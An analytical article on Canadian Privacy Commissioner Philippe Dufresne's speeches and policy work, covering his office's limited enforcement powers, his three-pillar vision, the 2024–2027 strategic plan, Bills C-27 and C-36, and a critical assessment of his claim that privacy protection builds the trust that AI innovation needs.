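# Philippe Dufresne's speeches on privacy as a precondition for trustworthy AI

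## Dufresne's office, his three-part vision and the 2024–2027 plan

Philippe Dufresne is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the official who oversees how federal institutions and many private companies handle personal information. Since he took office in June 2022, he has argued in speeches, annual reports and testimony to Parliament that privacy is a fundamental right, that protecting it helps innovation, and that artificial intelligence (AI) delivers its full value only if people trust it. Privacy matters for AI because developers train their systems on large amounts of data, including personal information, and users type more of it into the finished products. Since September 2025, Dufresne has also chaired the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of more than 130 data protection and privacy authorities.

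Dufresne spent 15 years at the Canadian Human Rights Commission, where he became senior general counsel and led the commission's side of a First Nations child welfare case that ended in the largest settlement of its kind in Canadian history, according to the transcript of his confirmation hearing on 13 June 2022 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2022). In 2015 he became law clerk of the House of Commons, its chief legal officer, and later led the legal team that defended the House's power to compel the production of documents. On 14 June 2022 he told a senator that he had applied to be commissioner on his own initiative, partly because both federal privacy laws were due for modernization (Senate of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner*, 2022). His seven-year term began on 27 June 2022, according to the conference biography *Philippe Dufresne*.

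### What the office can and cannot do

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) is independent of the government and reports to Parliament. It enforces the Privacy Act, which has governed federal institutions since 1983, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which governs the private sector and which the OPC has overseen since 2001. According to the OPC's *Vision, mission, raison d'être and operating context*, the office can investigate complaints, conduct audits, summon witnesses, compel evidence and report publicly on its findings.

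The OPC cannot order a company to change its practices or fine it. If a company refuses Dufresne's recommendations, he has to ask the Federal Court for an order, which can take years. The OPC found in 2019 that Facebook had broken PIPEDA through practices dating from 2013 to 2015. It went to court in 2020, lost in 2023 and won on appeal in September 2024. Facebook then took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada, which heard it in March 2026 and had not ruled by the time of the OPC's annual report for 2025–26, *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026).

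The position is much the same with government. In 2025–26 the immigration department declined to change how it answers requests for personal files after the OPC found it was systematically withholding parts of the files. In February 2026 the OPC asked for seven reforms to the Privacy Act, including the power to issue binding orders, according to Mondaq's *Canada launches review of the Privacy Act*.

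Dufresne therefore depends on agreement, and he usually gets it. Offending organizations accepted and implemented 87% of the OPC's recommendations, according to its *2024–25 Departmental results report* (2025). Speaking in public helps him secure that agreement. A company that has heard what he expects can fix a product before anyone complains, and he often speaks to members of Parliament, who could give him stronger powers. In 2025–26 the OPC counted 112 speaking engagements, conferences, meetings and similar events, plus 16 committee appearances and submissions on privacy matters.

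This also gives him a stake in the argument. The OPC calls a regulator with enough capacity and the right tools "a necessary precondition" for trust in the digital economy. That may well be true, but it is also an argument for increasing the OPC's budget.

### The three pillars

Dufresne told both chambers in June 2022 that his vision had three elements. He has called them pillars ever since:

1. Privacy is a fundamental right.
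2. Protecting it serves the public interest and helps Canada to innovate and compete.
3. It accelerates trust, both in Canada's institutions and in taking part in digital life.

Dufresne explained the three pillars at length in his first keynote as commissioner, *A vision for privacy* (2022), which he gave to the Canadian Bar Association that November. Under the first pillar, organizations may collect only what is demonstrably necessary and proportional, and the law cannot leave people to protect themselves by clicking "I agree". Where privacy and another interest truly conflict, privacy prevails. Under the second, such conflicts should be rare, because an organization that considers privacy at the start of a project can usually protect it and serve the other interest too. He drew this idea from his earlier jobs, where he had rejected what he called a false choice between human rights and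 national security. The third pillar is a prediction that people who trust the law to protect them will take part more freely in the digital economy, which is good for business. He said, for example, that if digital identity systems fall short on privacy and security, too few people will trust them for the benefits to appear.

Dufresne's three pillars have hardly changed. In June 2022 the third referred to trust in "the digital economy", but by the keynote it referred to participation "as digital citizens". He repeated that version in speeches the OPC published in late November 2022 and January 2023, turned the three phrases into full sentences in February 2023, and put the pillars at the front of his strategic plan in January 2024.

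He applied them to different technologies over time. At the Senate hearing he mentioned algorithmic decisions that could lead to profiling or bias. In the November keynote he mentioned AI once, alongside facial recognition, and his main cases were a Tim Hortons app that tracked customers' locations and the federal police's use of tools that can switch on a phone's camera and microphone. He said nothing about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of that month.

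Generative AI entered his work in 2023, when the OPC and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation of ChatGPT, as the law firm MLT Aikins recounts in *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The January 2024 plan named it as a priority. The 2024–25 annual report, which he tabled in June 2025, was titled *Prioritizing privacy in a data-driven world*. AI did not appear in an annual report's title until the 2025–26 report a year later. That report begins its survey of trends with the spread of AI and notes that 57% of Canadians had tried an AI tool, up from 25% in 2023.

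So Dufresne had already made a general argument about digital services, and he extended it to AI. That makes the argument hard to dismiss as a reaction to ChatGPT. But none of the three pillars is based on how AI systems work, so the link between privacy and trust in AI needs separate evidence.

### From pillars to a plan

Dufresne launched the plan on 22 January 2024, at the start of Data Privacy Week. In the news release, *Privacy Commissioner kicks off Data Privacy Week with launch of strategic plan* (OPC, 2024), he said he chose the priorities by considering where the office could have the greatest impact and where the risks of doing nothing were greatest. The plan, *A roadmap for trust, innovation and protecting the fundamental right to privacy* (OPC, 2024), sets three priorities for 2024–2027: protecting and promoting privacy with maximum impact, addressing privacy in a time of technological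 change, and championing children's privacy rights.

The priorities do not match the pillars one for one, since the pillars are beliefs about what privacy is and does, and the priorities set out how an office of some 230 people will divide its time. The first priority takes its purpose from the first pillar but is mostly about management: better use of data, more focused guidance, partnerships, and preparation for a new private-sector law. Preparing for that law was risky because Bill C-27, the government's 2022 bill on privacy and AI, was still before Parliament when Dufresne signed the plan. The bill died in January 2025, according to *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2025) on HillNotes, the Library of Parliament's research blog. The OPC had allowed for this by promising to press on "with or without changes to privacy law". Children had no pillar of their own, but appeared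 in the 2022 keynote as an example of why consent is not enough.

AI falls under the second priority. The OPC observes that people and organizations are eagerly adopting AI for convenience and efficiency, and that these technologies rely on extensive collection of personal information. That collection puts privacy at risk, but the OPC says developers can produce technology that is "responsible, trustworthy, and privacy protective" if they practise privacy by design, which means building in protection from conception instead of adding it later.

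The third pillar is about trust, or people's willingness to rely on a system, while the plan shifts the focus slightly to trustworthiness, or whether the system deserves that trust. Good design can make a product more trustworthy without anyone noticing, and people can trust a slick product that doesn't deserve it. The plan contains no account of how trustworthiness leads to trust.

Four initiatives follow from this reasoning:

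- **Internal alignment.** Staff are to learn more about emerging technologies, generative AI included, and share what they know so that it informs decisions on compliance.
- **Technical capacity.** The OPC will train its people, give them experience of using new tools, and draw on outside talent where it lacks its own.
- **Partnerships.** It will widen its network to more technology companies, business groups, academics and civil society experts, and work with universities on privacy-by-design projects.
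- **Privacy standards.** It will define clear and practical standards for technology, for example as templates or model contract clauses, and promote them through its investigations and its advice on privacy impact assessments, the documented reviews in which an organization sets out a project's privacy risks and how it will reduce them.

The fourth applies most directly to AI products. It also makes the innovation argument part of the OPC's work, since the office wants to present privacy standards as a competitive advantage and get Canadians to expect them.

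The expected outcomes are much less concrete. The OPC hopes for timely and consistent guidance, advice and compliance work; a greater capacity to anticipate and respond to privacy problems in new technologies; and partnerships that complement its own skills. None has a baseline, a numerical target or a deadline, and all concern the OPC itself. The office could report success on every outcome even if AI products were as intrusive in 2027 as in 2024. The plan leaves metrics to annual business plans.

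Like other federal bodies, the OPC reports on a set of indicators each year. These are the nearest thing to a public scorecard, but none is specific to AI. The OPC rewrote most of them in its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026).

| Indicator | Target for 2024–25 | Result | From 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadians who feel businesses respect their privacy rights | 90% | 40% | Dropped |
| Canadians who feel the federal government respects their privacy rights | 90% | 62% | Dropped |
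| Canadians who feel they know their privacy rights | 70% | 47% | Kept, target now at least 50% |
| Complaints answered within service standards | 75% | 62% | Split: at least 50% at intake, at least 75% of investigations |
| Formal recommendations implemented | 90% | 87% | Dropped |
| Recommendations on bills and studies adopted | 60% | 89.5% | Replaced by share of bills and studies with stronger privacy protection, at least 60% |

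The OPC said it wanted the indicators to match its activities and resources, and that reason has some merit. A small regulator has little influence over what Canadians think of every business in the country, and a 90% target was never realistic when the result was 40%. The new indicators mostly count things the office controls, such as at least 50 proactive enforcement or remedial actions and at least five new or updated pieces of guidance for organizations in the year. But the two measures of whether people feel that others respect their privacy were the closest thing in the framework to a test of the third pillar. The OPC can still ask the question in its surveys, but it no longer has a target that depends on the answer.

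### What the office delivered

The most visible product of the second priority is PrivIA, an AI tool that the OPC's technology team built after the office launched an internal AI strategy in 2024–25. Staff began piloting it in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026, Dufresne told federal privacy officials that the tool would help the office understand a technology it regulates and work more efficiently (*Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner at Access to Information and Privacy Communities*, 2026). He also wanted to lead by example, showing that an organization can adopt AI while protecting privacy. PrivIA is so far weak evidence of that. The annual report contains no figures on its number of users, accuracy or time savings, and a privacy regulator's own tool is an easy test because its builders have no commercial reason to collect more data than they need.

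On standards, the OPC issued guidance on biometric technologies such as facial recognition in August 2025 and added neural data to its list of generally sensitive information in February 2026. It planned to consult on a draft guide to predictive AI in 2026–27. The guidance in the 2025–26 report does not include the model contract clauses that the plan gave as an example. Through partnerships, the OPC produced a paper on synthetic media with three other Canadian regulators and wrote a Global Privacy Assembly resolution on human oversight of AI decisions, which 12 other authorities co-sponsored.

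The number of privacy impact assessments that federal institutions send the OPC is one of the few measures available over time. It rose from 81 in 2020–21 to 138 in 2024–25 and 181 in 2025–26. Dufresne has repeatedly promoted the assessments, but government policy already required them and the growth began before he arrived, so his speeches can account for only part of the increase.

The larger change was in how the office handles cases. In January 2025 Dufresne announced a transformation plan that cut executive positions by 10% and shifted effort from full investigations to early resolution, compliance letters and direct talks with companies. LinkedIn is the clearest AI example. After press reports that the company had begun training AI models on members' information without telling them first, the OPC approached it, and LinkedIn voluntarily paused the practice for Canadian members. It resumed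 in November 2025, after telling members they could opt out and taking technical steps to limit the personal information in its training data. This was far faster than the Facebook litigation, but the informal route ends without a formal finding on whether the original practice was lawful, so other companies have less guidance.

Short procedures were already the norm for ordinary complaints. In 2024–25, before the transformation took full effect, the OPC closed 89% of its PIPEDA complaints and 91% of its Privacy Act complaints through early resolution or summary investigations, both of which end in a brief report or letter. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada's annual report highlights actions taken* (2026) gives 2025–26 figures for early resolution alone, which closed 302 of 672 PIPEDA complaints and 975 of 1,661 Privacy Act complaints. Because the two years' figures cover different categories,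 they cannot show how much the share of complaints handled by short procedures changed.

The OPC received 3,044 complaints under PIPEDA in 2025–26, up 109% from 1,458 the year before. Privacy Act complaints rose 62% to 3,146. The office accepted 920 PIPEDA complaints, after accepting between 427 and 454 in each of the previous four years. Intake took 66 days on average, compared with a standard of 28.

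The OPC has not established why complaints rose, so the increase is not clear evidence of a collapse of trust in the age of AI. The office suspects several causes, including AI-enhanced search engines, which have made its complaint process easier to find. It accepted about 30% of PIPEDA complaints in both years, which suggests that the additional complaints were not mainly frivolous. If the office is right about search engines, AI has helped people use their privacy rights but has also overwhelmed the regulator with complaints.

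The office's funding has been uncertain throughout. The departmental plan projected that staff would fall from 237 in 2025–26 to 215 by 2028–29 as temporary funding ran out. In May 2026, Dufresne told a Commons committee that the government had since extended the funding for investigative backlogs by five years (*Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

The strategic plan is close to its end, and there is no sign of a successor. The 2026–27 departmental plan keeps the same three priorities, and in August 2026 the *OPC strategic privacy priorities* page still listed only those from 2024. Any new plan would have to account for Bill C-36, the June 2026 bill that would transfer enforcement of private-sector privacy law to a new commission.

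## Privacy as a fundamental right and the basis of AI regulation

Dufresne calls privacy a fundamental right, meaning that people need it to exercise their other rights. In April 2026 he told an audience in Venice that it was "an essential precondition for citizens' other freedoms" (Dufresne, *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Venice Privacy Symposium*, 2026). He cited a joint statement he had signed for the 75th anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to the statement, control of information about people's identity, thoughts and beliefs can curtail their democratic rights. For example, someone may stay away from a meeting that nobody has banned if she expects her employer or the police to learn that she attended.

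The argument that losing privacy threatens democracy is most convincing for political, medical and sexual information, and less convincing for data such as a shop's record of someone's shoe size. AI makes this distinction less clear because it can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Dufresne listed such inferences among his concerns about generative AI in *Keynote Remarks at the Big Data & Analytics Montréal Summit 2023*.

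Dufresne accepts limits on the right to privacy. In *Building trust*, a March 2026 keynote in Victoria, he discussed whether platforms should have to disclose information to prevent tragedies like the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. He accepted that Canadians need protection from imminent harm and asked for thresholds and safeguards. In November he sought to add necessity and proportionality tests to Bill C-22, which concerns the authorities' access to private data (Nichols, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Bill C-22 must change to protect Canadians*). His 2022 rule that privacy prevails in a true conflict therefore fits disputes with business better than disputes over public safety.

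### What the words would change in a statute

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects reasonable expectations of privacy, but only against the state, as the Department of Justice Canada explains in *Bill C-36* (2026), its review of the new privacy bill. Ordinary statutes such as PIPEDA govern retailers and AI developers, so a privacy right that binds companies has to come from a statute.

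The preamble of Bill C-27 recognized only a privacy "interest", as Samra noted for the law firm Gowling WLG. According to a committee transcript on openparliament.ca, Dufresne wanted both the preamble and the purpose clause to recognize privacy as a fundamental right, so that this would inform how the whole law was interpreted.

Whether a statute calls privacy a fundamental right matters because privacy law relies on terms open to interpretation, such as "appropriate" purposes and "meaningful" consent. Suppose a company wants to train a model on its customers' messages. If the statute lists privacy as an interest alongside commercial need, a regulator can weigh the two as equals. If it calls privacy a fundamental right, the company would probably have to show that its purpose is important, that it needs these messages, and that less intrusive data would not be enough.

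The Facebook litigation shows how much can depend on how courts interpret PIPEDA. Only 272 Canadians installed the app at the centre of the case, but Facebook estimated that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000, according to the legal clinic CIPPIC (2026). The Federal Court held that the commissioner had not proved that Facebook failed to obtain meaningful consent, but the Federal Court of Appeal found a breach under the same statute. The OPC then told the Supreme Court that judges must interpret PIPEDA "dynamically" as technology changes, according to MLex's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada weighs in with Supreme Court over Facebook breach* (2025). A purpose clause that named privacy as a fundamental right would give that approach firmer support in the text, though it would not determine the result.

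Some of Dufresne's allies thought an opening declaration would be too weak. During the debate on C-27, the digital rights group OpenMedia argued that recognition had to appear in the body of the law to mean anything. Daniel Therrien, Dufresne's predecessor, wanted it in section 12 as well, which set the test for appropriate purposes. He said that section would otherwise favour commercial interests (Tech Newsday, *Fundamental privacy rights of Canadian should trump business rights in conflicts*). Therrien expected real conflicts between privacy and commercial interests to be rare, but he wanted privacy to prevail when they occurred.

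Bill C-36 recognizes privacy as a fundamental right but does not guarantee that it will prevail over companies' interests. The Department of Justice still describes the bill as balancing people's interest in their information against organizations' needs. The department relies on that balance to defend the bill's limits on commercial expression, which the Charter also protects. Recognition would make overriding privacy harder to justify, but companies could still argue that their reasons were good enough.

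### From personal information to AI regulation

Dufresne applies the right to AI through a short argument, which he gave to a Commons committee in February 2026 and repeated in Victoria:

1. Developers use personal information to train and operate AI systems.
2. Privacy law governs how organizations collect, use and disclose personal information.
3. Privacy law should therefore be "at the heart of AI regulation".

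The legal premise is sound. Dufresne has said since 2023 that existing privacy law covers generative AI, and that year he cited a Federal Court of Appeal ruling that PIPEDA applies to Google's search engine. The factual premise is true of chatbots and hiring software, but much less true of a model that forecasts the weather.

Dufresne's premises show that privacy law applies to much of AI, but they don't establish his conclusion that it should be central to AI regulation. Tax law also applies to every AI company, and nobody would build AI regulation around it. Dufresne also needs to show that the most serious harms of AI involve the misuse of personal information.

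Dufresne asked for less in 2023, when Bill C-27 paired a new privacy law with a separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He wanted a formal right to be consulted on the regulations under the AI act. That act died with the bill, which is partly why privacy law has become more central to Canadian AI policy. The government's national AI strategy now relies on targeted laws, including privacy reform, instead of a general AI statute, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

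### Which risks privacy law reaches

In Victoria, Dufresne cited the second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He also quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who wants developers to meet basic safety standards before they can sell powerful AI systems. But Dufresne's proposed solutions were privacy by design, impact assessments, transparency and explanations.

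Those tools apply when a developer scrapes personal data for training, when a chatbot leaks what a user told it, when a company profiles its customers, and when someone makes a sexual deepfake of a real person. They also help with biased decisions about loans or jobs, since reviewing the data may expose the bias, although a system that fully protects privacy can still discriminate.

Privacy protections do little about a model that helps someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, because neither task requires anyone's personal information. They also do little about an autonomous system that escapes its operators' control, or about propaganda that depicts no real person. Dufresne acknowledged one such limit when a member of Parliament asked him about AI replacing white-collar workers. He said job protection was "slightly outside the scope" of his mandate, according to openparliament.ca's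 *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

The passage Dufresne quoted from the safety report was about cheap tools for making harmful synthetic content, a risk that privacy law partly covers. Tegmark's proposal is much broader. Developers can complete a privacy impact assessment before launch, as with a safety standard, but it examines what a system does with personal information, so a system could do well on it and still be dangerous in other ways. Dufresne has a good case for making privacy law one of the main parts of AI regulation, but the safety experts he cites are worried about harms that privacy law would not address.

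### The remedies

Under privacy by design, a bank that wants AI to decide loan applications would determine which facts the model needs before building the system, and leave out the rest. It would then write a privacy impact assessment covering the risks to applicants. Dufresne wants the law to require both. In 2023 he gave loans, job offers, insurance premiums and suspicion of unlawful conduct as examples of decisions important enough to need an assessment.

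In 2023, Dufresne recommended that people have the right to ask why an AI system made a decision that affects them, such as a bank's refusal of their application. In Victoria, he went further and said that organizations should be able to explain, on request, all predictions, recommendations, decisions and profiling by automated decision systems.

Some organizations may be unable to explain their AI systems' decisions. At the February hearing, Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal member, objected that neural networks are a "black box" with no decision process to inspect. Dufresne agreed that transparency is difficult when organizations themselves say they don't know how their systems reached a decision, and said the law had to change. A bank can usually report what data it used and which factors seemed to matter. But if it cannot trace the decision itself, a legal right to an explanation may produce only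 a plausible account that could be wrong. In these speeches, Dufresne has not gone as far as calling for a ban on using systems that nobody can explain for high-stakes decisions.

Dufresne offered human oversight as part of the response. The Global Privacy Assembly resolution he sponsored in Seoul in 2025 calls for meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI, particularly those that could affect fundamental rights. In the bank's case, a loan officer would need the time, information and authority to overturn the model's decisions. An officer who approves hundreds of them a day without seeing the reasons adds very little. Dufresne expects the resolution to become more relevant with agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. These systems also make oversight harder, because they may take many steps before anyone checks them. The resolution sets a common position for privacy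 regulators but does not bind the bank.

In December 2023, the OPC and its provincial and territorial counterparts issued a set of principles for organizations that develop, provide or use generative AI. These apply established privacy principles to the technology. The G7 privacy authorities had taken the same approach that June, when they urged companies to collect as little data as possible, state their purposes and keep to them, check data quality, secure the information and tell people how they use it. Companies can work from these principles without waiting for a new law. But developers have trained many generative models on huge amounts of text from the web, which is hard to reconcile with collecting as little data as possible.

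### An example: personalized pricing

On 23 November 2026, Dufresne testified to a Commons committee about algorithmic pricing, applying existing law to a specific use of AI. He focused on personalized pricing, in which a seller uses information about a person or group to tailor a price or offer (OPC news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee*, 2026).

Suppose an airline's software infers from a customer's searches that she has to get to a funeral, and raises her fare. Dufresne mentioned three PIPEDA requirements that would apply. The airline may use her information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and charging more because of a bereavement would probably fail that test. It also needs her meaningful consent, which a vague line about "personalizing your experience" is unlikely to secure. And it has to be open about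 how it uses her information, so it could not hide the practice.

A loyalty discount based on past purchases would be a harder case. It also uses personal information, but many customers would understand and welcome it, even though people outside the scheme pay more. Recognizing privacy as a fundamental right in the purpose clause might influence a close decision like this one. If the airline raised every fare as the plane filled up, it would not be personalizing the price, and privacy law would have little bearing on it, however unfair the fare seemed.

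Dufresne announced an exploratory consultation that would lead to guidance in the new year. He can use guidance to tell sellers which practices he considers acceptable, but PIPEDA gives him no power to order them to comply. According to the Government of Canada's backgrounder (2026), C-36 would address "inappropriate surveillance pricing". That wording leaves the regulator to decide the hard cases, and The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* observed that the details were still missing.

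### From Bill C-27 to Bill C-36

Dufresne made 15 recommendations on Bill C-27 in 2023. The minister responsible at the time agreed to recognize privacy as a fundamental right, but Dufresne told the committee that the minister had not said he accepted eight of the other recommendations, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Several of the 15 reappear in Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026. The table compares some of them, drawing on *OPC's 15 key recommendations on Bill C-27*, Dufresne's 2023 speech and the government's descriptions of the new bill.

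| What Dufresne sought in 2023 | What C-36 would do |
|---|---|
| Recognize privacy as a fundamental right | Recognize it |
| Protect children's privacy and best interests | Recognize children's best interests |
| Require impact assessments for high-risk activities | Require impact assessments |
| Let people request explanations of AI decisions that affect them | Increase transparency about automated decision systems |
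| Let people have their information disposed of, even where a retention policy applies | Let people request disposal in certain circumstances |
| Give the OPC more flexibility to negotiate and enforce compliance agreements | Move private-sector enforcement to a new commission |

According to the Government of Canada, C-36 would allow penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, and fines of up to $25 million or 5% for the most serious offences, whichever amount is higher in each case. Dufresne had long asked for stronger enforcement. In February 2026 he told the committee that order-making powers for the Privacy Commissioner should be "a top priority for Parliament". The bill creates those powers but gives them to someone other than the Commissioner.

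### The dispute over the new commission

A companion bill, C-34, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and other online services. C-36 would add privacy to the commission's work and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. One member would become the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, who would investigate complaints and issue notices of contravention that could include penalties and orders. The wider commission would review those notices, and companies could appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court. The OPC would keep only its oversight of federal institutions under the Privacy Act.

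The government argues that one body with varied expertise can deal more coherently with problems that involve both privacy and safety, such as age assurance (checking users' ages) and synthetic content. A sexual deepfake misuses someone's personal information and is also harmful content, so two regulators might investigate the same images and reach different conclusions.

The law professor Michael Geist rejected the plan on the day the bill appeared. In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, he objected mainly to the loss of independence. Both houses of Parliament confirm the Privacy Commissioner, who reports to them directly, whereas Cabinet would appoint the commission's five members and designate one for privacy. Geist also thought the commission would have too much to do. Privacy law covers banks, airlines, insurers and shops, and most of their work is unrelated to online harms.

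He found no peer democracy where one body regulates both privacy and online safety. Britain and Australia have separate regulators that coordinate on questions such as age assurance. These examples weaken the government's case because they suggest that regulators can pursue coherence without a merger. Canada's regulators can already coordinate to some extent through the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum, which Dufresne helped create in 2023, although a forum cannot settle disagreements the way a single commission can.

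Geist also asked whether the change could affect the European Union's adequacy finding, its decision that Canadian law protects personal data well enough for transfers from Europe. EU law requires an independent data protection authority, so much would depend on how well Canadian law protected the new commissioner from political pressure. Geist did not predict that Canada would lose the finding, but Dufresne warned in 2023 that countries risk losing adequacy and called Canada's privacy standards essential to doing business with Europe.

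David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, discussed the transfer with Geist on the Law Bytes podcast in July. The title of *Episode 275* describes the transfer as "unnecessarily risky policy". Loukidelis's view carries weight because he enforced a private-sector privacy law himself. "Unnecessarily" is also fair, since Parliament could strengthen enforcement without moving it, as C-27 would have done by giving the OPC order-making powers.

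OpenMedia has campaigned against the transfer as well. In *Fix Bill C-36*, it objects that the commission would report to the minister for AI, who is also trying to attract investment in the industry. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*, however, reports praise from some experts and concern from others.

Dufresne's response was measured. In his June 2026 *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*, he called the bill "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" and welcomed the fundamental right, the recognition of children's best interests, the impact assessments and the stronger enforcement powers. He only noted that the bill would transfer his private-sector responsibilities, and promised recommendations to Parliament "in due course". His restraint is understandable, because an open attack could look like an official protecting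 his own powers and might endanger reforms he had sought for four years. But it left others to argue for an independent regulator, although he had told Parliament only months earlier that the powers should go to his office.

There is no sign that he had published those recommendations by early December 2026. His November interventions concerned C-22 and algorithmic pricing. There is also no sign that C-36 had reached committee. In late July, Parliament's record listed the bill as awaiting debate at second reading, and Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected Parliament to decide its fate in the autumn session. C-34 was further ahead. According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November.

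Geist estimates that C-36, if Parliament passes it, will not take effect until about 2030, as Parliament Audit reported in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Dufresne's term ends in June 2029, so he would keep applying PIPEDA to AI companies until he left, without the power to give them orders. His successor would lose that responsibility when the new law took effect.

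## The claim that privacy builds trust and trust enables innovation

Because Dufresne cannot order AI companies to protect privacy, he tries to persuade them that it is good for business. He often says that privacy and innovation are "not a zero-sum game". He argues that when a company protects personal information, people trust its product and so use it, and that the innovation succeeds when enough people do.

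The G7 privacy authorities made the same argument in a joint statement in June 2025, at a meeting Dufresne hosted. As he recalled in *Keynote remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), they said that people feel trust when they are confident that organizations protect their data and use it responsibly, and that "where trust exists, innovation is embraced".

Dufresne's slogan that privacy and innovation are not a zero-sum game is much easier to defend than the reasoning behind it, because the slogan requires only some cases in which both gain. There could still be many other cases in which a privacy rule makes a useful product worse or stops anyone from building it.

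### How much Dufresne claims

Dufresne's speeches contain three claims of increasing strength:

- Protecting privacy helps people to trust a product.
- AI delivers its full value only if people trust it.
- Innovation depends on privacy.

Dufresne made a modest version of this claim in October 2025, in *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner at the Annual Conference* (2025). He said that people who can see that their privacy is a priority are "more inclined" to trust a new technology, and that a lack of trust "can" jeopardize the value of innovation.

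Dufresne usually argues that AI needs public trust to reach its full value. In May 2025, he said in *Keynote Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2025) that Canadians must have confidence in how companies develop AI if they are to "fully embrace it". In Victoria in March 2026, he said that the full value of AI "will only be maximized if it is accompanied by trust". He made his strongest claim in May 2026, when he called prioritizing privacy "essential to enable innovation". Taken literally, that is false, since companies have built plenty of new technology without prioritizing privacy. But he returned to full value in the next sentence, so the stronger wording was probably just emphasis.

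The claim about full value is hard to test because nobody knows what the full value of AI would be. Dufresne could blame any shortfall on distrust, and a distrusted product that sells well does not refute him. It also does not follow that privacy is necessary, since people might trust a chatbot because it is accurate or because their friends use it.

Some of Dufresne's statements are true by definition. The G7 authorities defined "responsible innovation" as innovation that builds in privacy and safety. His claim that safeguards are "the cornerstone of responsible innovation" follows from that definition, so it isn't evidence that safeguards will win a company customers.

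In May 2026 Dufresne also said that AI had to be "safe for individuals to trust", meaning that it had to deserve their trust. But a company earns money when people trust it, whether or not it deserves that trust. The business case for privacy therefore depends on customers being able to tell careful companies from careless ones, because otherwise a careful company pays for safeguards and gets no extra sales.

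### Checklists and brakes

In his December 2023 *Remarks at the Privacy and Generative AI Symposium 2023*, Dufresne compared generative AI to the early days of commercial aviation. He said Boeing introduced a mandatory preflight checklist after an accident in 1935, and other airlines followed. Passengers trust a plane more when they know the crew has gone through the list. He said such safeguards enable innovation instead of obstructing it, and likened them to good brakes in a fast car, presumably because a driver who can stop can safely go fast.

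The accident happened in military aviation, not commercial aviation. In October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, a prototype bomber, crashed during a US Army test at Wright Field in Ohio because the crew took off with the controls locked. Pilots then drew up checklists so crews wouldn't have to rely on memory. Boeing was a manufacturer, not an airline, and the plane had no paying passengers to reassure.

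The real history still supports Dufresne in one respect, because a simple safeguard helped a promising technology survive a disaster. The Model 299 became the B-17, and manufacturers built more than 12,000 of them. But the safeguard helped by making the plane safer to fly, and public trust had little to do with it.

The larger problem with both analogies is that people notice when planes crash or brakes fail, while privacy harm is often invisible. Pilots also have a strong reason to use the checklist, because a crash could kill them. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a woman's old forum posts, and the chatbot later repeats a false rumour about her to an employer. She doesn't get the job and never learns why. She may not use the chatbot herself, in which case she can't punish the developer by leaving.

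The OPC's *2024-2025 Public Opinion Research on Privacy Issues* (2025) reports that 67% of Canadian internet users often don't know where the information they share online goes or how companies use it, and that 71% find privacy policies difficult to understand. However, companies do have to tell people about serious data breaches.

The aviation analogy therefore supports regulation better than it supports the claim that protecting privacy will benefit organizations. Passengers rely on inspectors, and on investigators who publish the causes of accidents, rather than going through the checklist themselves. Dufresne's call for mandatory privacy impact assessments follows the same logic.

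### What surveys show about trust

Dufresne's main evidence about the public comes from telephone surveys that the OPC commissions every two years. In the OPC's *2022-23 Survey of Canadians on privacy-related issues* (2023), 93% of 1,500 respondents expressed some concern about protecting their privacy. In early 2025, 89% of 1,500 respondents did, and Dufresne now says "nine in 10".

These figures make Canadians sound more worried than they are. Respondents rated their concern from 1 to 7, and the OPC counted everyone who answered 3 or higher as concerned, including people below the midpoint of the scale. In 2025 about half chose 6 or 7. The response rate that year was only 4%, though it is hard to say which way that would bias the result. Interviewers said the survey was about "issues of interest to Canadians", so the topic probably didn't draw in people worried about privacy, and people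 who refuse to answer a stranger's questions may be those who care most about it.

The share of people who were extremely concerned about privacy has also changed little, from 34% in 2014 to 36% in 2025. Yet the share of Canadians who had tried an AI tool more than doubled between 2023 and the OPC's latest annual report. General concern about privacy is evidently a poor predictor of whether people will try AI.

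People's reported actions are better evidence. In 2025, 78% said they had refused to give an organization their information because of privacy concerns, and 52% said they had deleted or stopped using an account for the same reason. 41% had stopped doing business with a company that suffered a breach, up from 38% in 2022. People who were very concerned about privacy were more likely to have taken each of these steps.

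Dufresne concludes from such figures that organizations that prioritize privacy will have a competitive advantage. But the figures are self-reported and cover anything respondents have ever done, and the question about breaches did not ask whether the breach was why they left. Even if it was, avoiding a company that lost its customers' data is different from seeking out one that protects data unusually well. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that bad privacy can drive customers away than that good privacy attracts them.

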